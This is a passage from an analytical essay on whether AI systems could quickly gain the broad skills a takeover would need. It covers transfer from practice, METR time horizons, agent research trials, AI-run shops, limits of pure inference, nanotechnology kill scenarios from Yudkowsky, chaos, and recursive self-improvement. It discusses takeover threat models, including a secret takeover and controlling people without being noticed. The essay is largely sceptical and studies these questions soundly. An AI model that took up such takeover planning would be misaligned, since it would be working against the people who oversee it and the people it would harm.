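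Reed starts from the observation that AI systems become good at what they practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes training exercises for AI developers. The company says an engineer there spends about a week building each exercise, which is meant to fix one failure noticed in a leading model. He thinks developers wouldn't need to fix failures one at a time if skill at one task reliably spread to others.

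For most jobs, Reed adds, the material for practice doesn't exist. The internet holds a huge amount of code, which is the programmer's actual work, but for most other jobs it holds description and advice. He jokes that nobody has a GitHub (the website where programmers share their code) for "closing a Series B, winning a knife fight, or negotiating with Houthis". He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes well about strategy in the board game Dominion, he says, but isn't great at playing it.

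Reed argues that even if future systems can learn from far fewer examples, they will still learn nothing from no data. He doubts that simulated practice would solve this, because a system that has never run for office can't tell whether its simulated elections resemble real ones. He also thinks that some of the necessary facts don't exist until somebody acts, an idea he traces to the economist Friedrich Hayek. For example, nobody, including the customers themselves, fully knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them.

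In 2025, AI Futures Project had already answered a similar argument from Narayanan and Kapoor, who pointed out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop. A teenager can learn to drive within months without practising every day, and some drive tolerably well after 10 to 20 hours. AI Futures Project therefore blames the delay on how inefficiently the cars' software learned, and sees no reason AI couldn't eventually learn at least as fast as a teenager.

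The teenager still needs those hours on a real road, so the example doesn't refute Reed's claim that practice is necessary. But it suggests that a little practice might be enough. If one copy of a system could learn to manage a shop in three months on the job, its owner could copy it to ten thousand shops the next day. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a fast learner inside a data centre, because there would be no varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems to be the weakest part of his case, because developers could test a learning method on thousands of unfamiliar games, programming languages and scientific datasets. They still wouldn't know, though, whether it would work for dealing with customers and suppliers.

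Reed warns that some of his claims are bombastic and that his view of what data the companies hold is partly a guess. He expects superintelligence to come through years of using AI throughout the economy, which would give people more warning than a breakthrough in a closed data centre. His argument therefore mainly challenges the assumption that fast progress would bring broad abilities, and has much less bearing on what AI might eventually be able to do.

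### Mathematics

Practice at checkable tasks has taken AI systems far in mathematics. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, and OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis and proved that VP ≠ VNP. Developers can't have trained the models on these answers, because nobody had them. If the results hold up, skill gained on solved problems has carried over to problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

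That is real transfer, and more than many sceptics expected. But mathematics stays checkable even when a problem is unsolved, because a program can check every line of a proof written in a formal language. A model can also try a thousand approaches and fail at 999, because one correct proof is enough. A manager couldn't try a thousand pricing schemes this way, because the failures would drive customers away.

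People had also chosen the problems long before and agreed on what would count as a solution. Disproving an old conjecture doesn't test a more open-ended part of mathematics, which is deciding which questions are worth asking.

### What time horizons measure

METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, publishes a widely used measure of AI progress called the time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that shows how a system's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

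The 80% horizon is much shorter. In METR's first results, in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those two figures fit a simple rule:

odds of success = 50% horizon ÷ length of the task

The system has even odds of completing an hour-long task and odds of four to one, or 80%, on a 15-minute task. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to one, which would require a task that takes a person about 36 seconds. The slope of the curve differs between models, and extrapolating it that far is not very reliable. But the rule shows why the 50% figure is a poor guide to work in which a single failure has serious consequences, as it would in a secret takeover.

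Time horizons have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, but the recent figures are unreliable. METR's longest tasks take people about 16 hours, and Ord notes that METR says the current version of its test can't estimate horizons beyond that. The best systems of 2026 have reached this range. When a system completes most of the longest tasks, its success rate doesn't fall to 50% anywhere in the data, so its estimated horizon depends on guesses about how it would do on longer tasks.

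Ord's main concern is that, even if METR had an endless supply of tasks, an infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test. He compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate machines. A machine that succeeds at 90% of its jobs averages ten jobs per failure. At 99.9% it averages a thousand, and at 100% the average is infinite, although the success rate has risen by only ten percentage points. A system with an infinite time horizon might still be less creative than a person, or worse at learning on the job, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power.

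Long tasks require a system to plan, keep track of its work and correct its mistakes, all of which would help it run a company. So the growth in horizons is some evidence that these more general skills are improving. It would be better evidence if more of the tasks lacked a clear test of success. AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes one of the more impressive long projects, in which Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. But the agents could check at every stage whether their compiler worked.

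### Research without an answer key

Scientific research combines checkable work with decisions that no program can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how a model that analyses tables of data could detect that new data no longer resembles what it was built for. The original authors had submitted their papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and they graded the agents' papers as they would grade a submission.

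Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model usage, further credit for experiments, its own computer and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented computers and ran hundreds of experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators beforehand, nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

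Both papers were poor. They scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the original authors rejected both. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches, but it settled on one after five. The other agent tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that there were no useful signals. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap". Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although they had judged in their own reviews that the papers weren't good enough.

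Those reviews identified many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have redesigned the research. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as a reward in training, which would make research partly checkable. The trial can't show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. One outside review tool also recommended accepting early drafts.

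Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Narayanan and Kapoor, who helped run the study, have long argued that AI will transform the world only gradually. NeurIPS also rejects most human submissions, and no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. On the other hand, the agents didn't use all their time and money, so a larger budget might not have helped. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the trials with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and saw nearly all the same failures.

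Agents have done much better on checkable research. Kirgis and colleagues list several experiments in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, for example by making a small language model train faster. AI-written papers have also passed peer review, but that is weaker evidence than it sounds. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed about roughly a quarter, so a developer who submits enough papers can expect some to get through. It is unclear how much of the work of improving AI is open-ended. If most of it consists of raising a fixed score, agents with poor research judgement could still speed it up a good deal.

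### A shop and a café

Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, has put agents in charge of real businesses. In the general design, a lead agent acts as chief executive, other agents handle purchasing, logistics and messages to customers, and people do the physical work (Fortune, 2026).

The company's San Francisco shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. The agent in charge, called Luna, had $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made nearly all the decisions about planning and stock. Luna designed the logo, chose the goods and hired two people, though Andon Labs signed the lease and helped with permits. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute.

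KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop had lost $62,000 after four months. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for about $30,000 of that. Luna approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It answered 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". It also offered to send an employee money through a payment service where it had no account.

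An agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, managed the café in Stockholm on a smaller budget of $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. Within about a month it had spent more than $16,000 and taken $5,700 in sales. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread, and other days it ordered too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can consider at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account.

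Practice doesn't seem to have solved the problem. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days in November. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

Like the research agents, Luna and Mona could do most of the separate steps but were bad at judging whether the whole was working, which fits Reed's argument. But no human manager ran a matching shop or café for comparison, and plenty of new businesses lose money at first. Andon Labs never expected the San Francisco shop to make much money, and Luna didn't run on the strongest model available. Some of the mistakes were failures of memory, which engineers may be able to fix with better record-keeping. The trials show that these agents weren't good managers in 2026, but they are weak evidence of how good a manager the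 same training could eventually produce.

Benchmarks for office work need similar care. Snorkel AI, which makes such tests, asked agents to build financial models in spreadsheets. The best agent, OpenAI's Astra model with OpenAI's coding tools, passed 15.8% of 101 tasks. This may not be a sign of poor transfer from coding to finance, since the best agent on one of Snorkel's coding tests scored only 16.6%. Benchmark designers choose hard tasks, so a low score may reflect that choice more than the kind of work. Scores also depend on the tools around a model. The same Astra model passed half as many of the finance tasks when it ran in ChatGPT.

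### What would show transfer

To demonstrate transfer, a system would have to improve at open-ended work its developers hadn't trained it to do, since success after targeted training would show only that practice works. A company could open twenty similar shops with equal budgets, assign ten at random to AI managers and ten to people, compare their profits after a year, and repeat the trial with newer models. If the AI managers' profits rose relative to the people's while developers worked only on the models' mathematics and coding, and nobody corrected the AI managers' individual mistakes, that would be strong evidence for transfer. If coding scores kept rising and the AI-run shops did no better, Reed's view would look much more plausible.

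To test research skill, one could give agents fifty unpublished questions instead of two and hide from the graders which papers an AI wrote. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger set of papers, though the original authors would probably still recognise their own papers.

The experiment may be hard to run for long, because developers have a strong incentive to train their systems on any job that pays. Reed suggests that AI companies might take over one industry after another, collecting data as they go. Their systems could then become good at most work even without transfer, but only as fast as the companies could arrange for them to practice it.

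Poor transfer would also affect some of Bostrom's six superpowers more than others. Hacking is largely checkable, since an intruder either gets into a computer or doesn't. Much of AI research is checkable too, but strategy and economic productivity are far less so. A system could therefore become a superb hacker long before it could plan and manage a takeover that lasted for years.

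## Can thinking replace experiment and measurement?

Open-ended work is hard to practise partly because results from the physical world come slowly. A chemist has to wait for a reaction, and a doctor may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked. The machines in fast-takeoff stories wait very little. They design a new technology by thinking, and it works more or less the first time. Whether a real system could do this depends on how much it could infer from existing data and how much it could calculate instead of testing.

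### A few frames of video

The boldest claim about inference comes from *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a short story that makes an argument. In a world where one person in a thousand is as smart as Einstein, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern. After about six weeks, people have received some four million bits, which form a picture of another universe. Two more pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and physicists use them all to work out the other universe's laws. The senders live far more slowly than people do and aren't very bright. People eventually persuade them to provide internet access, and have nanomachines running in the other universe within three of the senders' days.

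Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that data can teach anyone only so much, since each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. But four million bits could in principle single out one possibility among 2^4,000,000, and one defender of the claim guessed that general relativity would fit into less than a kilobyte of computer code, or about 8,000 bits. The number of bits therefore doesn't rule the feat out.

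The forum writer titotal, a computational physicist, replies that bits help only if they depend on the quantity one wants to know. A 400-megapixel photograph taken with the lens cap on contains almost no information. Yudkowsky also says that a bit carries no information about a quantity it is uncorrelated with, so the dispute is about how much a video of an apple depends on the laws of gravity.

Three frames are enough to calculate an acceleration. If the apple is at heights x₁, x₂ and x₃ in frames that are a time t apart, then

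acceleration = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) ÷ t²

At 30 frames a second, the part in brackets is about a centimetre for an apple near the ground, which a webcam can detect. A fourth frame would show whether the acceleration was constant. *Seq Rerun That Alien Message*, a later discussion of the story, summarises its claim as roughly that a large team could deduce something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two.

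Newton's theory goes much further and holds that all masses attract each other, but the video contains almost no evidence of this. If two 100-gram apples were half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, even in a perfect vacuum. (Titotal's figure is ten times smaller, apparently because of a slip, but this doesn't affect the argument.) One pixel of the video might cover half a millimetre, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kg, a delicate balance, and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

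Other explanations fit the same video at least as well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Explaining the fall by mutual attraction would require assuming an unseen object some 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple.

General relativity is even further out of reach. By the ordinary rule for updating on evidence,

odds after the video = odds before × (chance of this video under general relativity ÷ chance of it under Newton's theory)

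Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same pixels for a falling apple, so seeing those pixels doesn't change the odds between the theories. If the machine weighted theories by simplicity, as AIXI does, and general relativity took 100 more bits to write down, general relativity would start with about 10³⁰ times less weight than Newton's theory, and the apple wouldn't change that. Astronomers could tell the theories apart because Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts.

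Titotal reads Yudkowsky as saying that the machine would think these theories likely, but Yudkowsky claims only that it would consider general relativity, perhaps without ranking it first. He may well be right about that, since mathematicians invented the geometry Einstein used before he needed it. But a hypothesis that the machine can't tell apart from its rivals is of little use for building anything. In the story, for example, brilliant physicists work for years on the first picture and still have two leading theories. They need the second picture to eliminate one, and the third forces them to make major revisions to the other.

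A real AI could look up general relativity in an encyclopedia, and titotal agrees that no real system would have only a webcam to learn from. The limits of reasoning from so little data matter where nobody has yet made the relevant measurements.

### Designing molecules without testing them

*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) describes the route to nanotechnology in which a machine orders proteins by email and has somebody mix them in a beaker. Yudkowsky calls it a "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI could kill everyone, meaning that a real superintelligence would do at least as well. In the full version, the first tiny factory builds machines out of diamond-like material. These machines copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, and kill everybody at the same moment.

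Here the machine already knows the basic laws, because physicists worked out the quantum mechanics of atoms a century ago, but it lacks a practical way to apply them. If each particle in a set can be in one of two states, a full quantum description needs a separate number for every combination of states. Two particles have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and 300 have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a computer couldn't store the description of 300 particles even if it kept one number on every atom. A memory a million times larger would make room for only about 20 more particles.

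Physicists therefore use approximations. In a later essay, titotal compares how long two standard methods take to calculate how electrons behave in a material, using a 128-core computer. The faster method is less accurate.

| Electrons in the calculation | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

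A medium-sized protein has more than 10,000 of the electrons that such a calculation has to include. More computing power helps much more here than with an exact description. With the less demanding method, a computer a million times faster could handle a hundred times as many electrons. But even the more accurate method is off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide when physicists use it to predict the energy an electron needs to carry a current, which determines the colour of an LED.

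Titotal puts the chance at more than 99% that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan would require a good deal of trial and error to get right. Titotal admits that this is one physicist's impression. The estimate covers only this plan, not takeovers in general.

Yudkowsky can point to protein folding as a good answer to part of this. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. For years, critics had told him that even a superintelligence couldn't predict how a protein folds, because the simulation would take too much computing power. AlphaFold 2 didn't simulate the proteins' electrons, because it had learned which sequences of amino acids go with which shapes. The computing power needed for an exact simulation is therefore a poor guide to how much a good answer needs, as with the delivery routes that come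 within a fraction of a per cent of the best.

AlphaFold learned from measurements, however. Its training data came mainly from the Protein Data Bank, which had collected about 170,000 structures since 1971, many of which had taken months of laboratory work. AlphaFold could extend these experimental results to proteins nobody had measured because the new proteins were mostly similar to the old ones. Designing a machine made of proteins, with parts that have to move and respond to signals, is harder than predicting the shape of one protein. There is also no archive of working diamond machines to learn from.

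The main objection in *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* is that thinking cannot replace experiment. A very clever system could learn from much less data than people need, but it would still need some, and a new kind of nanomachine would raise questions that no past experiment had answered.

Such questions arose in one attempt to build with diamond. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led a project to build a nanofactory, starting with a tool for placing carbon atoms on a diamond surface, two at a time. In one set of simulations, the better version of the tool failed to leave the atoms behind in four runs out of five. In a later, more detailed simulation, it succeeded every time. Only one laboratory team joined the project, and it gave up on diamond after ten months. Imaging single atoms on a diamond surface is extremely hard,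 and without an image nobody could tell whether the tool had worked. The simulations of the tool could not have revealed that problem. A superintelligence might have considered the imaging too, but it would have needed to know how microscopes perform on real diamond.

Defenders reply that the plan doesn't depend on diamond. Living cells are already molecular machines that copy themselves, and a modified bacterium might be deadly enough. That is a fair point, and biology is also the field where experiments have produced the most data. But one participant in the discussion observed that people who have cited the same mechanism for years should become at least a little less confident when it turns out not to work.

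Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, says in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that hardly anyone has tried to settle such disputes. Many forecasters expect that a vast population of AI researchers would invent nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI systems could quickly become very capable, but says forecasters have thought hard about the researchers and very little about how difficult the inventions would be. It wants people to pick a technology, specify the number of AI workers and their equipment, and then estimate how long the work would take.

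Such estimates can succeed. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that one burning gunpowder could not. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples to make its point. Tsiolkovsky was right about the physics, but engineers still needed decades of building and testing before the first rocket reached space in 1944.

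### Getting by with fewer experiments

A superintelligence could run experiments too, so it may only need to get by with fewer of them. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that very fast minds would sometimes have to wait. It compares their situation to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast.

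The supplement argues that thinking can shorten the other hour too, since existing data may already contain the answer. A researcher can also replace one slow test with many quick ones, or run several tests together and separate the results afterwards. Engineers already make such adjustments. They test software constantly because tests are quick and easy to run, but they spend years planning a space probe and pack it with instruments because they can launch it only once.

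Repeating a quick test can make the overall result much more reliable, but it removes only errors that vary from test to test. If a test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests will be right about 98% of the time. But if a drug affects cells in a dish differently from the way it affects people, repeating the test in a thousand dishes will produce the same wrong answer.

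Another suggestion is to skip the test and build something that works whichever theory is true. The designers of GPS satellites, for example, allowed for Einstein being either right or wrong about time. This works well when there are two possibilities, but with ten independent unknowns, each with two possible answers, the device would have to work in 1,024 cases.

*If Anyone Builds It* also points out that astronomers waited until 1919 to test general relativity on new observations, although the theory had already explained the motion of Mercury. A better reasoner wouldn't have needed to wait. This is a strong example of an answer hidden in old data, and there are probably many more. But Einstein could do without a new experiment because astronomers had already spent a very long time measuring Mercury's position.

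### Chaos

In some systems even excellent measurements soon lose their value. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos theory to look for tasks at which no amount of intelligence would help much. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the first measurement is wrong by a small amount δ, then after a time t the forecast is wrong by about

error = δ × e^(λt)

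where λ is the rate at which errors grow. If λ is 1 per day, the error multiplies by about 2.7 every day. A forecast stays useful until its error reaches some size E that makes it worthless, which happens at

t = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(E ÷ δ)

Measurements a thousand times more precise make δ a thousand times smaller, and since ln(1,000) is about 6.9, they add about seven days of prediction. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another seven days. According to Heninger and Johnson, forecasters' weather simulations become less accurate after about ten days than a guess based on past weather for that place and season. Better instruments and models can extend this limit, but not indefinitely, because quantum mechanics sets a minimum error for any measurement.

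Much about a chaotic system can still be predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could find such patterns that people have missed. They also describe systems in which even the averages change unpredictably.

Heninger and Johnson take the argument furthest when they apply it to people. Single neurons and small networks of neurons sometimes behave chaotically. If the whole brain did too, a machine might be unable to predict how a particular person would respond, which would make precise long-term manipulation harder. They say nobody knows how much chaos in neurons affects behaviour. In any case, much human behaviour is predictable enough for advertisers and fraudsters, who need only a fraction of their targets to respond.

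A planner may also not need a long forecast, because controlling a system can be easier than predicting it. No one can say which way a broomstick balanced on end will fall, but many people can keep one upright on a palm by moving their hand whenever it tips. In the example with λ = 1 per day, if a controller measures and corrects the system every hour, errors grow by only about 4% between corrections.

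This is a good reply to the claim that chaos makes a system unmanageable, but it does little to support the idea that thought can replace measurement, because control depends on constant measurement. The controller also needs enough force to push the system back, which nobody has for a hurricane. A machine that planned to control people's behaviour this way would have to keep watching them and intervening, which would give them more chances to notice.

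### Marginal returns to intelligence

If thought helps a great deal with some problems and hardly at all with others, it makes sense to ask how much it helps with each. Dario Amodei proposed this in 2024. Economists speak of the marginal return to labour or land, which is how much more one gets by adding a little more of it. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wants people to think about "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way. He lists five things that could hold back even "a country of geniuses in a datacenter":

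- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but can't choose between them without results from larger accelerators.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
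- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on the speed of travel.

Amodei thinks a superintelligent system would find ways around many of these limits over time. It could develop a cell test to replace an animal test, or design a larger particle accelerator. He therefore rejects both the idea that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

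His main evidence comes from biology, his former field. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often if there were many more talented, creative researchers. For instance, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind CRISPR but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes, which a better mind might have seen sooner.

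The CRISPR case is perhaps the best support for Yudkowsky's view that people overlook what they could learn from their data, but it relies on hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew thousands of other curious facts about bacteria, and most of them led to nothing useful. Someone who didn't know in advance which fact mattered would have needed to test many of them, although a large population of AI researchers could do that in parallel. The tenfold figure is also a guess by Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI.

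Other critics think he is too cautious. One asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way around a given bottleneck, and another suggested that humanoid robots alone could make laboratory work ten times as fast. Either may be right in the long run. But the robots would first have to exist in large numbers, so the robot argument supports eventual power better than it supports a takeoff that surprises everyone.

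### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Amodei's list leaves out a kind of data that exists only in the habits of people at work. Zeiss, a German company, makes the mirrors for the machines that print the most advanced computer chips. According to Noahpinion, if one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. On a mirror one metre across, the bump would be about a nanometre high, or a few atoms.

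Noah Smith writes that nobody, even at Zeiss, knows how the company does its work. The skill consists of a huge number of small tricks, and each employee knows different ones, often without being aware of them. Smith calls this distributed tacit knowledge. He thinks that if Zeiss's methods could fit in a document, spies would have stolen it by now, and if a few former employees could explain them, a competitor would have hired those people. Another of his examples is rare earth refining, where Chinese companies have built up small chemical tricks over four decades.

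A superintelligence that had read everything ever published would not have read about these tricks. It might rediscover them, but it would need a factory to do so. Smith expects AI to get around this problem by observing factory work. A company could give its workers smart glasses and gloves that record their movements, put sensors throughout the plant, and let an AI suggest small changes. Many would fail, but the company could keep the ones that worked and quickly try more. Smith points out that this approach relies less on great intelligence than on a computer's ability to handle a lot of data.

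This seems plausible for a company that wants it to happen. But the AI would learn from recordings and trials on real equipment, so it would still rely heavily on measurement. An AI acting against people's wishes would also have to get the workers to wear the glasses. Until it did, it would depend on companies like Zeiss for the chips it ran on.

### A trial with laboratory novices

A few experiments have tested whether AI can supply the practical skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. A randomly chosen half could use the internet but no AI. The rest could also use the leading models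 of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with certain safety filters switched off. The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

These models had outperformed experts on written tests of biology, but they made little difference to how many novices completed the work. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have helped substantially or slightly hindered the novices.

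People with AI did get further through the steps of most tasks, even when they didn't finish. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, presumably because a video can show how to do something with one's hands. The models also made mistakes in purely mental work, often recommending the wrong sequences and materials for a task that involved assembling DNA.

The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests don't translate directly into laboratory results, but it is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. So few people finished the core tasks that only a very large effect would have shown up clearly. The models are more than a year old, and an expert or a well-designed robot might have made better use of them. A more capable model might watch a novice through a camera and correct each mistake as it happened.

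### Who made the discovery?

The trial didn't test whether an AI could make a discovery that would otherwise take years of laboratory work. A claim that an AI had done so would be hard to judge if the AI had seen unpublished results. For example, a laboratory might study an enzyme for several years and share its findings with an AI, which then works out what the enzyme does.

The AI would not have replaced those years of work. It might still have contributed an important idea, since people who have studied something for years can miss what a newcomer sees. Measuring that contribution would require comparing the AI's idea with what the laboratory had already concluded. A cleaner test would be to give a model only published data, record its prediction with a date, and have a laboratory that had never worked on the question run the experiment.

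## How far and how fast could self-improvement go?

AI research avoids some of the delays in chemistry and medicine. Testing a new training method takes computers and time, but researchers don't have to grow cells or wait years for patients to recover. If AI systems could do this research themselves, progress might speed up a great deal. Most fast-takeoff stories depend on this recursive self-improvement. But the process could slow down or stop early, and writers disagree about how soon that would happen.

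### Recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book describes the process with a simple relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power here means the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance means how hard it is to get gains from that effort. At first people supply all the effort, but a system that is good at AI research supplies more of it as the system improves. If recalcitrance stays constant, the system's intelligence then grows exponentially.

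Recalcitrance may rise too, as Benthall points out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015). Suppose the effort always equals the system's current intelligence, which starts at 1 on an arbitrary scale. If recalcitrance stays at 1, the system reaches 1,000 after about seven units of time. If recalcitrance also equals the system's intelligence, gains get harder to find as fast as the effort grows, so the system gains only one point per unit of time and takes 999 units to reach 1,000.

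Benthall doesn't claim this example disproves an intelligence explosion. He wants people to estimate recalcitrance for particular abilities, and he starts with prediction. A system could predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. But its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits their speed. Without evidence, it has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions, and it has to get new data from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system could not improve very far just by rewriting its own software, and that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

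These limits are real, but nobody knows how close present systems are to them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so developers in 2019 were very far from the limit. Systems can also produce some of their own data for tasks whose answers can be checked.

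Bostrom gives several reasons to expect AI to improve very quickly once it nears the human level. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls these reasons circular. For example, Bostrom suggests that a new AI might become much more capable within days by reading huge amounts of text. The essay replies that somebody first has to design an AI that can learn so much from reading, and the AI's reading speed doesn't show how long that design will take. Bostrom also suggests that developers might suddenly move a promising system to much larger computers. The essay argues that they would already be using nearly all the computers they could get. Developers have since continued to increase the computing power in their training runs four- or fivefold a year, which supports the essay's view.

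The charge of circularity is fair if Bostrom meant to show that a fast takeoff is likely, but his examples still describe ways one could happen. One commenter defended Bostrom's argument that the gap between a dull human and a genius is tiny on the full scale of possible minds. According to the essay, the gap's size is no guide to how long an AI would take to cross it, but a shorter distance should usually take less time. Another commenter quoted Christiano's observation that systems often go from terrible to excellent within days of training. Christiano thinks this has little to do with takeoff speed, which depends on how much better each finished system is than the one before it.

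### Harder problems and more researchers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad collects evidence that research usually gets harder as it goes on. He compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He also cites computer chips. Engineers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling increased eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

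Thorstad also argues that lasting, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Many defenders of the idea imagine a machine as far above people as people are above mice, which would require growth to continue through several orders of magnitude. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. This objection is strongest against the most extreme scenarios and much weaker against Karnofsky's, in which a very large number of human-level systems is enough.

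The chip example also shows why harder research does not have to end fast growth. Capacity grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the effort needed for each doubling grew only eighteenfold. If the chips could have done the research themselves, research labour would have grown much faster than the difficulty. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) similarly argues that if AI systems automate AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In chipmaking, though, extra researchers could not have replaced the factories and equipment that each new generation of chips required.

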